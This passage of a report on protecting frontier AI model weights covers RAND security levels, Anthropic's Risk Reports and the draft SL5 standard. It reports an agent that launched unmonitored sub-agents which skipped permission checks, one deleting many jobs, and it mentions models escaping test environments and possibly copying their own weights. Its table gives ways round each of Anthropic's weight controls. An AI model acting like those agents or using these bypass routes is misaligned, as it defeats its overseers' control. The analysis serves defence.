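The stricter levels in RAND's report give a developer a lot of control over its staff. At level 4, the developer reviews what employees publish, sets rules for their social media posts, requires them to report relationships, and monitors them for signs of disloyalty. These measures may stop spies, but they also make it harder for an employee to tell outsiders about a dangerous model or a reckless decision. If information is strictly compartmentalised, few employees may know enough to recognise either problem.

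Automated research would make this worse. A company's leaders normally depend on many people who can object, resign or refuse to help. If a secret model does most of the research, a small group could use it with little resistance from colleagues, and people outside the company would know little about it.

A developer can reduce these dangers without making its weights easier to steal. It can publish test results and let trusted evaluators examine confidential evidence, as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its unpublished data on automated research. RAND's level 2 includes ways to report wrongdoing and protection for those who use them. Some security measures also restrict leaders. For example, a rule that nobody can access a model alone also applies to the chief executive. This works only if someone has the authority to enforce the rule against the chief executive, which security measures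 alone can't guarantee.

#### Whether deterrence needs weak security

The most developed case against very strong security is about deterrence between states. Hendrycks and colleagues propose a system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals threaten to disable the project. Rivals must be able to detect and disrupt the bid, so the system depends on espionage and sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues include theft of weights in their ladder of escalating actions. In a table of policy options, they recommend a medium level of security.

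*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, a rival could threaten only a missile strike, creating "a dangerously unstable situation". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that relatively weak security may be useful because it lets countries spy on each other's progress, but that security must still be strong enough to stop other actors from stealing weights or important secrets. The paper treats the right balance as an open research question.

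However, deterrence doesn't require that rivals be able to copy the model. A cap on outgoing data would hinder the theft of weights far more than it would hinder a spy sending a short report on a project's progress, and a saboteur can attack a data centre's power supply from outside. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest inspections that would let rivals check a project without learning its secrets. Theft may even weaken deterrence, since it puts a second state at the frontier instead of holding the first one back.

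Protection against theft can't be completely separated from protection against sabotage and spying. Vetting employees and checking hardware keep out saboteurs as well as thieves, and shielded rooms make it harder to learn anything about a project. The conflict with deterrence is therefore greatest at SL5, since a leading power could still get past SL4 with a top-priority operation. The protection against terrorists and insiders that Hendrycks and colleagues ask for is closer to SL3, which would leave the weights exposed to routine operations by many intelligence agencies, not only those of the United States and China. If deterrence is the goal, SL4 seems a better compromise than SL3 or SL5.

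Deterrence may not work well enough to justify weaker security. *Against racing to AGI* supports deterrence as a promising strategy, but warns that it risks military escalation and expects it to slow AI progress rather than stop it permanently.

Among security levels, the deterrence argument counts only against SL5. It also raises a problem for making SL5 a precondition for automating research. If a rival knows that a project will start automating research as soon as nobody can disrupt it, the rival has a reason to attack before the protection is finished. Inspections would have to begin before SL5 is in place to remove that incentive.

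## How well developers are protected today

The leading AI companies can probably keep out most criminals, but Anthropic admits that it can't keep out a capable state, and it believes that no other frontier developer can either. The evidence comes from the companies' own statements, estimates by outsiders and a handful of incidents. None of it is a public test of whether somebody could steal a leading model's weights. A company's admission of weakness is the most credible evidence, because the company has little reason to invent one.

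### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first it published under its rewritten policy, describes a security programme for the models that need ASL-3 protection. At the time, these included Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks remain out of scope. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models would add little to the harm such states could do. In February it instead said that it cannot yet stop such attackers, because doing so "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

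Anthropic lists ten notable controls on access to its weights. The last column of the table, which is not from Anthropic, gives one plausible way a well-resourced attacker could get around each control.

| Control | What it does | A possible way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows the transfer of multi-terabyte weights and makes it easier to notice | Copy the weights slowly, or carry storage out of the building |
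| Two-person approval | A second employee must approve access to the weights | Deceive or recruit the second employee |
| Approved software only | Blocks unknown programs on employees' devices | Exploit a flaw in an approved program |
| Hardware security keys | Makes fake login pages useless | Take over a device after its owner has logged in |
| Approved devices only | Only devices that Anthropic manages can log in to systems that contain weights | Compromise one of those devices |
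| Cloud storage restrictions | Stops anyone writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter | Attack the cloud provider's own systems |
| Hourly logins for privileged accounts | Limits how long a stolen session is useful | Stay on the device and wait for the next login |
| Separate network zones | Makes it harder to move from a less sensitive system to a more sensitive one | Exploit a flaw in the systems that connect the zones |
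| Central monitoring | Flags unusual patterns automatically | Imitate an employee's normal work |
| Limits on where requests come from | Rejects valid credentials used from outside approved networks | Work from inside an approved network |

The controls are much stronger together than separately. A criminal who tricks an engineer into revealing a password still needs the engineer's hardware key, an approved device, a colleague's approval, and a way to get terabytes of data past the limits. But many of the ways around the controls start with an employee's device or cooperation. A state that recruits an engineer with access to the weights, or secretly takes over that engineer's laptop, has already got past several of the ten controls.

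Anthropic's most effective protection against such an attacker is probably its limit on outgoing data, though it doesn't publish the figure. If the cap were one megabyte per second, copying out two terabytes of weights would take about 23 days, compared with less than two hours for the theft in *AI 2027*. The extra time helps only if somebody notices the transfer before it finishes.

The protections Anthropic lists amount to SL3 at most, and somewhat less against insiders. They don't include an isolated network, and many of them rely on software, while RAND rules out relying on software at critical points from SL4 upwards. Anthropic may have protections it doesn't list, and it redacted part of its entry on two-person approval.

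It also says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with standards such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Audits against these standards can show that a company has sensible controls and follows them, but not which class of attacker the controls would defeat, which is the basis for RAND's levels.

### What changed by August

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, the appendix on weight security has the same ten controls and the same exclusions as in February. Anthropic also says that no frontier developer currently meets the bar of stopping sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks. This is good evidence about Anthropic but weaker evidence about its competitors, because Anthropic presumably can't inspect their systems and its own shortfall looks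 less embarrassing if everyone shares it.

Anthropic also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying which six. This is a reasonable precaution, because a list of weak points would help a thief. But outsiders, who know that most of the controls have some limitation, cannot tell how serious the limitations are.

In the same appendix, Anthropic explains why the problem is getting harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security is uneven, which creates more places to attack. Models are improving faster than defences, and as they improve they attract more capable attackers. Stealing the weights is also becoming relatively more attractive, because tighter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to get a model's abilities without safeguards any other way. If Anthropic is right about these trends, a developer that keeps the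 same defences will be easier to steal from each year.

By August, a thief also had more to gain. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses Model 2, which Anthropic intends only for internal use. Anthropic tested it on problems from its own past research, excluding those Mythos Preview could already handle reliably. Model 2 found the cause of 62.8% of the remaining problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would mean a model could fully substitute for its research staff. Mowshowitz writes that it would be "extremely bad" if someone stole Model 2, and he objects that Anthropic still protects the model's weights only at ASL-3.

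Outsiders have checked parts of Anthropic's reporting. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, which does not cover weight security. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal use of AI and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one for the August report.

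It is harder to say how well OpenAI and Google DeepMind are protected. OpenAI has made general remarks about encryption, and Google DeepMind has made general remarks about exceeding its own recommendations, but in these remarks neither company claims to have reached a particular RAND level. Anthropic has admitted more than the other two, but it is not necessarily less secure.

### Estimates near SL3

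People outside the companies have estimated where they fall on RAND's scale. In 2025 the security researcher Lisa Thiergart judged that most labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, describes the security of frontier AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not nation states.

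The difference between these estimates may reflect progress of about one level in a year, or equally two people's different impressions, since nobody has published a common method for assigning a level. No public audit confirms either estimate or shows that any developer has reached SL3.

The 2026 estimate also seems to rate Anthropic's security slightly too high, since the company claims to protect against only unsophisticated insiders. The company could be better protected than it claims, but outsiders can't credit it for unpublished controls they don't know about.

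A single security level for the whole industry leaves out differences that a thief could exploit. If several developers have models of similar ability, the thief can target the developer with the weakest security. The thief can also choose between copies of one company's weights, since one copy may be on a well-guarded cluster and another on a partner's machines. The estimates also appear to describe security in general, though a company's training methods may be much less protected than its weights.

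A real audit would have to include attacks by people as skilled as the attacker in question. At SL3, a good commercial testing firm could probably do much of this, but higher levels would need a government's help. The developer would have good reason to keep the details secret, but could still publish who did the testing, which attackers the testers imitated and whether they got the weights.

### Incidents and what they say about theft

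Recorded incidents show that intruders can get into parts of an AI company or use its models without permission. Some are often cited as evidence about weight theft, but they are mostly indirect evidence.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in 2023 a hacker reportedly broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about the company's technology. The incident is evidence about how well algorithmic secrets are protected, since employees routinely discuss them in messages. Model weights are far too large to be stored in a chat system, and an intruder who can read messages may still be several steps from the servers that hold the weights, although the messages could help, for example by revealing who has access. The incident is also three years old, and OpenAI has changed its security a good deal since.

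The more recent case involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The key let them use models outside their assigned work. The route was open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights or customer data and did not get into Anthropic's core networks.

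*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what may be the same event, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release.

An API key is much less valuable than the weights. Its holder can ask the model questions and could save the answers to train another model, which is what Mowshowitz would worry about most. But Anthropic can cancel a key, as it did here, while it has no way to disable a stolen copy of the weights. The incident is little evidence of whether the ten controls would have stopped someone from stealing the weights, because the contractors never got far enough to encounter most of them.

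More worryingly, Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip, after weeks in which its own monitoring had apparently not flagged it. Anthropic's limit on outgoing data works by giving the company time to notice a theft. At the illustrative cap of one megabyte per second, an attacker could remove 1.2 terabytes in two weeks, or 60% of a two-terabyte model. Anthropic presumably watches the systems that hold its weights far more closely than a supplier's platform, but the limit still depends on the company noticing in time.

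#### A control that had failed without anyone knowing

The August report also describes a failure unrelated to theft that affects how much weight to give the company's statements. From May 2025 to April 2026, the roughly 50,000 people who gave feedback on Claude's answers through outside vendors used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests. They had about 133 million exchanges with it. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so the gap produced no warning signs.

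Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. But its February Risk Report, published in the middle of those eleven months, had listed real-time classifiers among Anthropic's ASL-3 protections and rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic revised that rating to "low".

A company can describe a safeguard in good faith while the safeguard is switched off for a large group of users, and the same could be true of a control on the weights. So a list of controls is mainly evidence of what the company intended to have in place. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the failure, and a developer that discloses fewer failures hasn't necessarily had fewer.

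In another, smaller incident, an Anthropic employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because of the damage, but a thief, or a model trying to copy its own weights, would avoid causing visible damage. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping the checks, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone who uses such clusters.

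Models also got out of test environments and into real systems several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of these cases. They are evidence about how well developers contain their models rather than how well they protect them from theft.

#### What the lack of a known theft shows

The lack of a publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025 is weak evidence that no state has succeeded, because state attacks rarely become public. Suppose, for illustration, that each successful theft by a state has a 10% chance of becoming public. After five thefts, the chance that none had become public would still be 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. The lack of a confirmed theft is better evidence that no criminals have succeeded, because they would be more likely to sell the weights, publish them or demand a ransom.

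### The cloud providers' machines

Even if Anthropic's own controls all work, it does not own most of the places where Claude runs. Customers can use its main models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly. In November 2025 Habryka argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the weights are therefore only as safe as those companies' machines.

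Habryka's argument starts from Anthropic's policy at the time, in which the company promised to be highly protected against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres where copies of Anthropic's model weights are in use. With a senior executive's approval, a team at one of these companies could have practically unlimited physical access to the machines, and Habryka thought it could probably extract the weights. All three companies have a commercial interest in advanced AI, so they have more use for the weights than most corporate spies would. He concluded that Anthropic was probably in breach of its policy.

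Habryka thought a theft of this kind was unlikely, with about a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. Critics replied that it would be a serious crime, that executives could go to prison and that the damage to the provider would far exceed any gain. These are good reasons to expect no theft, but they concern the provider's motives, and Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attacker whether or not a particular member was likely to attack.

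Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and had made no exceptions. Habryka then asked whether this meant that none of the providers could extract the weights, even with high-level executive support. Clinton pointed to the May 2025 amendment that excluded sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, likewise said the scenario was out of scope.

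These replies are consistent only if people at a cloud provider can count as "insiders". Habryka thought this stretched the word badly. Everyone he had asked took it to mean Anthropic's employees or, at most, its contractors. He pointed out that on the wider reading, Anthropic could hand unencrypted weights to a competitor's chief executive without breaking its policy. Karnofsky found the wider reading natural, since people with authorised access are about equally hard to stop whoever employs them. He was also less worried about corporate rivals than about terrorists and other small groups, so he thought protection against most opportunistic attackers was enough for models of that ability.

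They also disagreed about how many people the exclusion covered. Habryka had expected 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders and thought Karnofsky's reading raised the number to 2,000 or 3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. They were partly counting different people. The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to systems that *process* weights, which could include a technician who services the machine but isn't allowed to read the data on it. Karnofsky said he had been thinking of people authorised to access the weights themselves and wasn't sure why the policy was worded that way.

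The number of people with access matters more for theft by states than for theft by the providers, because a state that can recruit one technician doesn't need an executive's approval. Dean assumes that 0.5% of American developers' employees with privileged access are spies. At that rate, the chance of at least one spy is 22 to 39% among 50 to 100 people and more than 99.9% among 2,000. The rate may be quite different for data centre staff, most of whom may never work near a machine that runs Claude.

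Karnofsky guessed that people who could log in to machines holding the weights, but weren't authorised to access the weights themselves, would find it quite difficult to take them. He had the impression that Anthropic was highly protected against partner employees in that position, though he hadn't followed all the details of how it vetted its partners' security. If he is right, the technician is much less dangerous than the headcount suggests. But neither he nor Clinton explained publicly what would stop a provider from taking the weights if it used its full control of the hardware, and Clinton said that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships.

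Whether Anthropic broke its policy has mattered less since the company replaced that policy in February 2026. Karnofsky had said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, but the February Risk Report still defines sophisticated insiders the same way, and its passages on scope don't mention cloud providers' staff.

By August, Anthropic itself was citing the uneven security of its computing providers as a reason its weights were getting harder to protect. This supports Habryka's broader point, though not his accusation. Anthropic is now building some of its own data centres, which will give it more control over who has access to the machines. The security of the copies that run at Amazon, Google and Microsoft will still depend on how well those companies vet their employees and on what the hardware lets those employees see.

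## What protection against nation states requires and how long it takes

A developer has to change its buildings, chips and staffing as well as its software to keep a capable state from stealing its model weights. RAND lists these changes in its SL4 and SL5 benchmarks. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI companies, has drafted a standard for the changes that take longest. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic says it has already met its own threshold for automated AI research.

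### Storage

At SL3, a developer keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it doesn't share with other organisations. Researchers can't make extra copies for experiments, and a new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. These rules mainly prevent forgotten copies.

At SL4, every copy of the model sits in what RAND calls a protected setup, which can be one server or a whole data centre. The setup is physically separate from other systems and has only a few defined connections to them, so an attacker who has taken over the company's ordinary network still has to get through one of those connections. It also needs at least its own room, away from windows and from thin walls shared with another occupant, so that a neighbour can't easily eavesdrop. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet these requirements, although a more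 customised service might. Anthropic may therefore need different arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft before it can claim SL4 for the copies they run.

At SL5, the developer has two options. It can keep the weights on a completely isolated network, where information is rarely taken out, and only with approval from several people and on an encrypted device that can hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Alternatively, it can put the weights in a device modelled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that stores an organisation's most important encryption keys and uses them without revealing them. The AI version would answer requests and allow limited fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), but its hardware would have no way to output the weights, so even an administrator working for a foreign state could use the model but not copy it.

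In 2024 RAND knew of nobody who had built such a device, yet it expected developers to need one for every model in regular use, including internal use. The Task Force avoids this problem by putting internal use on the isolated network as well. This suits a model that automates a company's own research, but it doesn't help if the company also wants to sell that model over the internet.

### Use in training, research and products

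A developer has to let some software read the weights, and any such program could leak them. SL3 requires copy-resistant software for authorised staff, which is hard to design. Even if a function returns only one weight at a time, a program can call it a trillion times to copy the weights. An engineer who can choose how the software scores the model's errors can use the scores to work out the weights. RAND notes that many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research (the study of how a model works internally) do not meet the SL3 requirement because they give full access to the weights.

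RAND suggests three ways to let people work anyway. They can be limited to functions the security team has reviewed, run any code they like in an environment that lets very little data out, or work freely in a closed room with no connections and no personal devices.

At SL4, simple special-purpose hardware replaces general-purpose machines at the boundary of the protected setup, so an intruder can't run their own program there. The developer also uses confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only inside a protected area and runs only code that the developer has audited and signed. This should protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer, for example through a zero-day in its operating system.

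Confidential computing doesn't yet protect against an attacker who can open the machine. RAND pointed this out in 2024, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, the Task Force's 2026 draft, reports that chip suppliers still don't promise to stop physical attacks. Some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the computer's main processor rather than the AI chip.

The Task Force also describes a "composition attack", in which an attacker who controls the host computer could have the chip run approved operations that are each safe on their own, but in an order that reveals the weights. A developer could have the chip check the whole sequence, or permit only larger bundles of operations that it has verified as a unit. The Task Force lists as an open question whether either defense is feasible for ordinary training and research.

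SL5 adds defences against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as a computer's timing or radio emissions. The developer ensures that the time a calculation takes does not depend on the weights, and adds noise and delays to outside connections.

### People with access

RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights with limited output, up to 50 to work with the weights in an isolated room, and up to 20 to copy them. Some of RAND's experts thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical.

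Limiting how many people can copy the weights helps, but not enough against a state. If 0.5% of staff with privileged access are spies, as Dean assumes, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one of the 20 people who can make copies is a spy. The higher security levels therefore try to prevent a single spy from stealing the weights. At SL4, even two people acting together need further approval to physically reach them. Changes to the code that controls access must also wait at least 24 hours. Without that delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' laptops could propose a change overnight and approve it before anyone noticed.

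At SL5, nobody is alone with the system. If spies were spread randomly at Dean's rate, the chance that two people working together were both spies would be one in 40,000. But a state wouldn't recruit at random, and one spy might deceive an honest colleague. RAND also calls for armed guards at the site and personal protection for executives and others who handle sensitive material, because a state can threaten people as well as bribe them.

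### Chips and other hardware

At SL3, a developer buys from suppliers with a good security reputation, but at SL4 it needs an audit of the code inside every device. RAND singles out network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. Popular machine-learning software would probably also fail SL4's review because it depends on so many other programs.

SL5 allows only hardware that the developer made itself or that a highly reliable source, such as a national security agency, has recommended. Staff inspect devices on the isolated network about once a week for drill holes, replaced cables and hidden electronics. These measures target states that tamper with equipment before delivery or during maintenance. Since AI developers don't manufacture their own chips, they need cooperation from suppliers and a government to meet the hardware rule.

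Electronic equipment in a data centre gives off signals that an attacker near the building may be able to read. SL5 calls for roughly the same protection against this as top-secret intelligence material receives. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such emissions outside classified settings. A developer therefore can't reach SL5 by ordering a building to the usual commercial standard.

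### Limits on outgoing data

A model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Copying it would take a thief about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte, because models still work fairly well with only four bits per weight, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size of a model is at most a tenth of its real size. The table applies RAND's example limits to the one-terabyte model.

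| Level | What the limit covers | Limit | Time to take the whole model | Time to take a useful tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | One type of research access | 400 kilobytes an hour | About 285 years | About 29 years |
| SL4 | All continuous connections | 5% of the weights a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 | Everything that leaves an isolated network, including disks and paper | 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 2 months |

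RAND equates the SL3 figure with about 100 bits per second, but it is closer to 890. The SL3 limit is low because it covers only one route, and other interfaces may have no cap. SL4's limit covers every network connection and is built into the hardware, for example as a cable that can't carry more data, so even an attacker who controls every computer in the building can't raise it.

SL5 includes all the SL4 measures, so the 5% limit on continuous connections still applies, even though the SL5 figure looks less strict. The 50-gigabyte limit also caps how much people can take out by any method, and each transfer needs approval. For models larger than 12 terabytes, the 50-gigabyte limit is the stricter of the two.

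SL4's limit is severe for a commercial product. For a one-terabyte model, five per cent a year is about 1,600 bytes per second. At roughly four bytes per token, the whole protected setup could produce about 400 tokens per second, far too few for a popular chatbot. A developer could run many setups, each with its own limit, but thieves who controlled 20 of them could take a different twentieth of the model from each and have all of it within a year. *AI 2027* describes a theft of this kind. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by these figures, both groups could be right about different uses, since a research team that mostly needs short results could work within a limit that would make a public service unworkable.

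Even a perfectly enforced limit leaves several ways to do harm:

- Algorithmic secrets can fit under any practical limit, and people can simply memorise some of them, as IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out.
- The model's answers have to leave the building if anyone outside is to use them. Fifty gigabytes of text a year is about 12 billion tokens, which may be enough to train a useful imitation.
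- An intruder can use the model where it is, and instructions for a weapon might fit on a few pages.
- Sabotage needs data to come in, not go out.

Security staff also have to notice the theft in time, and the Foundation for American Innovation warns that monitoring tools designed for ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre. Staff may also hesitate to shut down a suspicious cluster because idle chips are expensive. And if much smaller models acquire the same dangerous abilities, a limit that would once have delayed theft by years may delay it by only weeks.

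### The Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force started in March 2025 and is part of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. About 100 specialists work on its technical side. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks Anthropic's Jason Clinton and OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, among others, but states that the people it thanks don't necessarily endorse it. Their involvement is evidence that the companies take SL5 seriously enough to contribute, but it doesn't show that they will adopt it.

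The Task Force wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its draft adds 43 controls, in ten families, to a catalogue of security controls from NIST, the American standards agency. The draft concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff, because nobody can add these at short notice. Ten of the controls mainly refer developers to NIST's existing advice on supply chains. A developer could complete all 43 and still fall well short of SL5, which the Task Force expects to need many more controls.

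The Task Force's design puts all training, research and internal use on an isolated network. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the most sensitive models and the systems that need direct access to them. Each enclave must be in a single building.

Only software on an approved list may run in an enclave, and the developer must first test and cryptographically sign all code. Nobody may write and run code there interactively. These rules prevent an intruder, or a model, from starting its own program next to the weights. They would also make automated research nearly impossible, so models inside an enclave send their experiments to confined machines elsewhere on the isolated network, where code can run without a full human review.

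The control against data theft requires a hardware limit on how much data leaves each enclave, and regular tests in which the developer tries to get data out. The developer sets the limit so that stealing the weights would take too long to be worthwhile. The Task Force hasn't yet proposed a number, but it suggests ways to send less data out, such as combining results or sending a short experimental plan to a less capable model outside. It also suggests removing a model's written reasoning before passing on its answer. That would save a lot of data, but staff outside the enclave could then not check the reasoning for signs of misbehavior.

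Physical access is stricter than in an ordinary data centre. The Task Force sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Only those at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs a continuous escort, and the developer logs what they do. The developer rescreens the top group every 13 months, but it can use only information that a private company may lawfully obtain, and the Task Force isn't sure that this is enough against a state.

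The control on purchasing has the longest lead time. Contracts for AI chips must require that each chip can prove its identity, keep its memory closed to the host computer, encrypt its links to other chips, reject unsigned code and resist tampering. Suppliers have to include these features before they finalise a design, so developers have to request them years before the chips go on sale. The same control also calls for shielded racks that weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The shielding stops eavesdroppers and guards against a model that learns to send messages by varying its own hardware's emissions.

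The Task Force acknowledges several unsolved problems. It doesn't know whether long-distance links between sites can withstand attacks by a state, even with two encryption devices from different suppliers. For now, enclaves may not connect to each other directly, and large transfers between them have to travel on encrypted drives, which could rule out training one model across several sites. The Task Force also expects the best available screening of incoming data to fail against sophisticated attackers, so a developer could follow the whole standard and still train on poisoned data. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings. The Task Force questions whether this gives real assurance, and it seems a weak basis for telling the public that a developer has reached SL5.

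Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first public draft from July, examines threats and gaps and makes basic recommendations. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, from the law firm Wiley, says the final version may end up in government contracts. That would give developers a commercial reason to comply, though the final version might not be as strict as SL5.

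### Lead times and the arrival of automated research

RAND wrote in 2024 that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take "significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy. Five years from the report would be mid-2029, but RAND gave that figure only as an example, and the time runs from when somebody starts the work. RAND says it avoided measures that need novel research, which suggests that SL5 is mostly an engineering problem. However, its list of unanswered questions about the sealed device for weights suggests that this part may still need research.

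Some of the work is much quicker. RAND thought developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and setting up programmes against insider threats. These are mainly SL3 measures. RAND gives no separate estimate for SL4. It probably takes less time than SL5, but it also depends on new hardware and changes to data centres.

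The Task Force's own dates vary slightly. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart, who leads the group with Philip Reiner, aimed for the option of SL5 within three years, "ideally shorter" (Thiergart 2025, *Security*). The draft standard gives 2028 or 2029. The table compares these dates with the developers' own. The Task Force cites the statements by OpenAI and Amodei as reasons for urgency.

| Event | Date |
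|---|---|
| Anthropic says it has met its threshold for automated AI research | November 2026 |
| Earliest date Anthropic finds plausible for automating or dramatically accelerating top research teams | Early 2027 |
| AI autonomously builds its next generation, if Amodei's "1–2 years" from January 2026 is right | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| OpenAI expects to have automated researchers | By 2028 |
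| Developers could choose SL5, if the Task Force succeeds | 2028 or 2029 |
| SL5 is in operation, if a developer chooses it immediately | Up to six months later |

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* accepts that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after automated AI research. It allows three to six months to activate SL5. Even if the option to activate it exists at the start of 2028 and activation takes three months, SL5 would begin almost a year and a half after Anthropic declared its threshold met. If the option comes at the end of 2029 and activation takes six months, the gap would be more than three and a half years. OpenAI's date is close enough to the Task Force's that OpenAI might have SL5 in time, but only if it has already ordered suitable chips and buildings.

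A developer can activate SL5 within six months by moving its models and turning on stricter rules if the shielded buildings, secure chips and vetted staff are already in place. Preparing these is the slow part, so a developer that has none of them in 2028 can't activate SL5 simply by deciding to. It has to pay for the preparation before anyone knows whether it will use the option.

Dean estimates that moving from level 3 to level 5 would take 12 months, assuming a top-priority government effort, which could speed up construction and vetting. Nevo proposes roughly this kind of national effort in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. But a government can't easily add security features to chips that suppliers have already designed, so 12 months seems optimistic unless the necessary hardware exists when the project starts.

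A developer could protect a small project sooner. RAND includes an isolated room among the options for SL3, and a few researchers could use one to study a finished model. Isolating a data centre is far harder when thousands of chips there train new models and a company's whole research staff depends on the results. Automated research needs a data centre of that size, so protecting it would still take a long time.

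### How AI helps attackers and defenders

The attackers of 2028 will also have better tools. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told an American congressional subcommittee in June that advanced models can now find new software flaws and carry out complex cyber tasks on their own. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. His evidence included a UK AI Security Institute test in which a version of GPT-5.5 solved a complex cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. The result shows that a model can combine many steps of an attack, but not that it could steal weights from a data centre with an alert security team.

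Meserole argued that these abilities followed a long trend and should have surprised nobody. In early 2025, researchers published a forecast that models would score 87% on a software engineering benchmark by early 2026. Leading models then scored around 80%, and Mythos scored 93%. AI companies benefit if people see their models as unsurprising, but this published forecast was fairly accurate. If the trend is that steady, a developer designing a data centre now should plan for the models that attackers will have when it opens.

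According to Meserole, the same models can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them, sort through security alerts, and rewrite old software in safer programming languages. An AI developer can also use its best model before anyone else can. SL4 makes this advantage more valuable because it cuts the most critical software down to an amount that people can review thoroughly. A model that finds nearly every flaw in a small program may remove most of the zero-days that a state would have used there. The same model would leave more flaws in a large office network, where an attacker may need only one.

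AI's speed could help either attackers or defenders. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows two days to install critical updates on staff devices and seven days on production systems. Both periods are too long if an attacker's model can turn a newly published fix into a working attack within hours. AI can also help developers write and test their own fixes faster, but they still have to wait for suppliers to release theirs.

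AI may also change who can carry out an attack. RAND based its security levels on what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that their abilities might change. If a criminal group with a strong model can now find as many zero-days as an intelligence agency could in 2024, the SL3 measures might no longer stop the group they were meant for. A developer that kept the same measures would then have dropped a level.

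Physical defences should stay effective for longer. A hardware limit on outgoing data works however good the attacker's software is, and an isolated network gives a remote attacker nothing to connect to. But AI does little to speed up building a shielded data centre or vetting its staff, so a developer can't count on its own models to deliver SL5 quickly once SL5 is needed.

AI's effect on security inside the isolated network is less clear. The Task Force treats a model that works against its developer as a kind of insider, but the draft standard has no measures specifically for this threat. Automated research will also produce more code than people can check, so developers will want AI reviewers. The Task Force warns that attackers may write code designed to fool these reviewers. Meserole suggests that for riskier work, no AI agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted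 content and the ability to communicate externally. An isolated network removes external communication for every agent, which is a good reason to build one even if the rest of SL5 comes late.

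## What closing the gap would cost a developer

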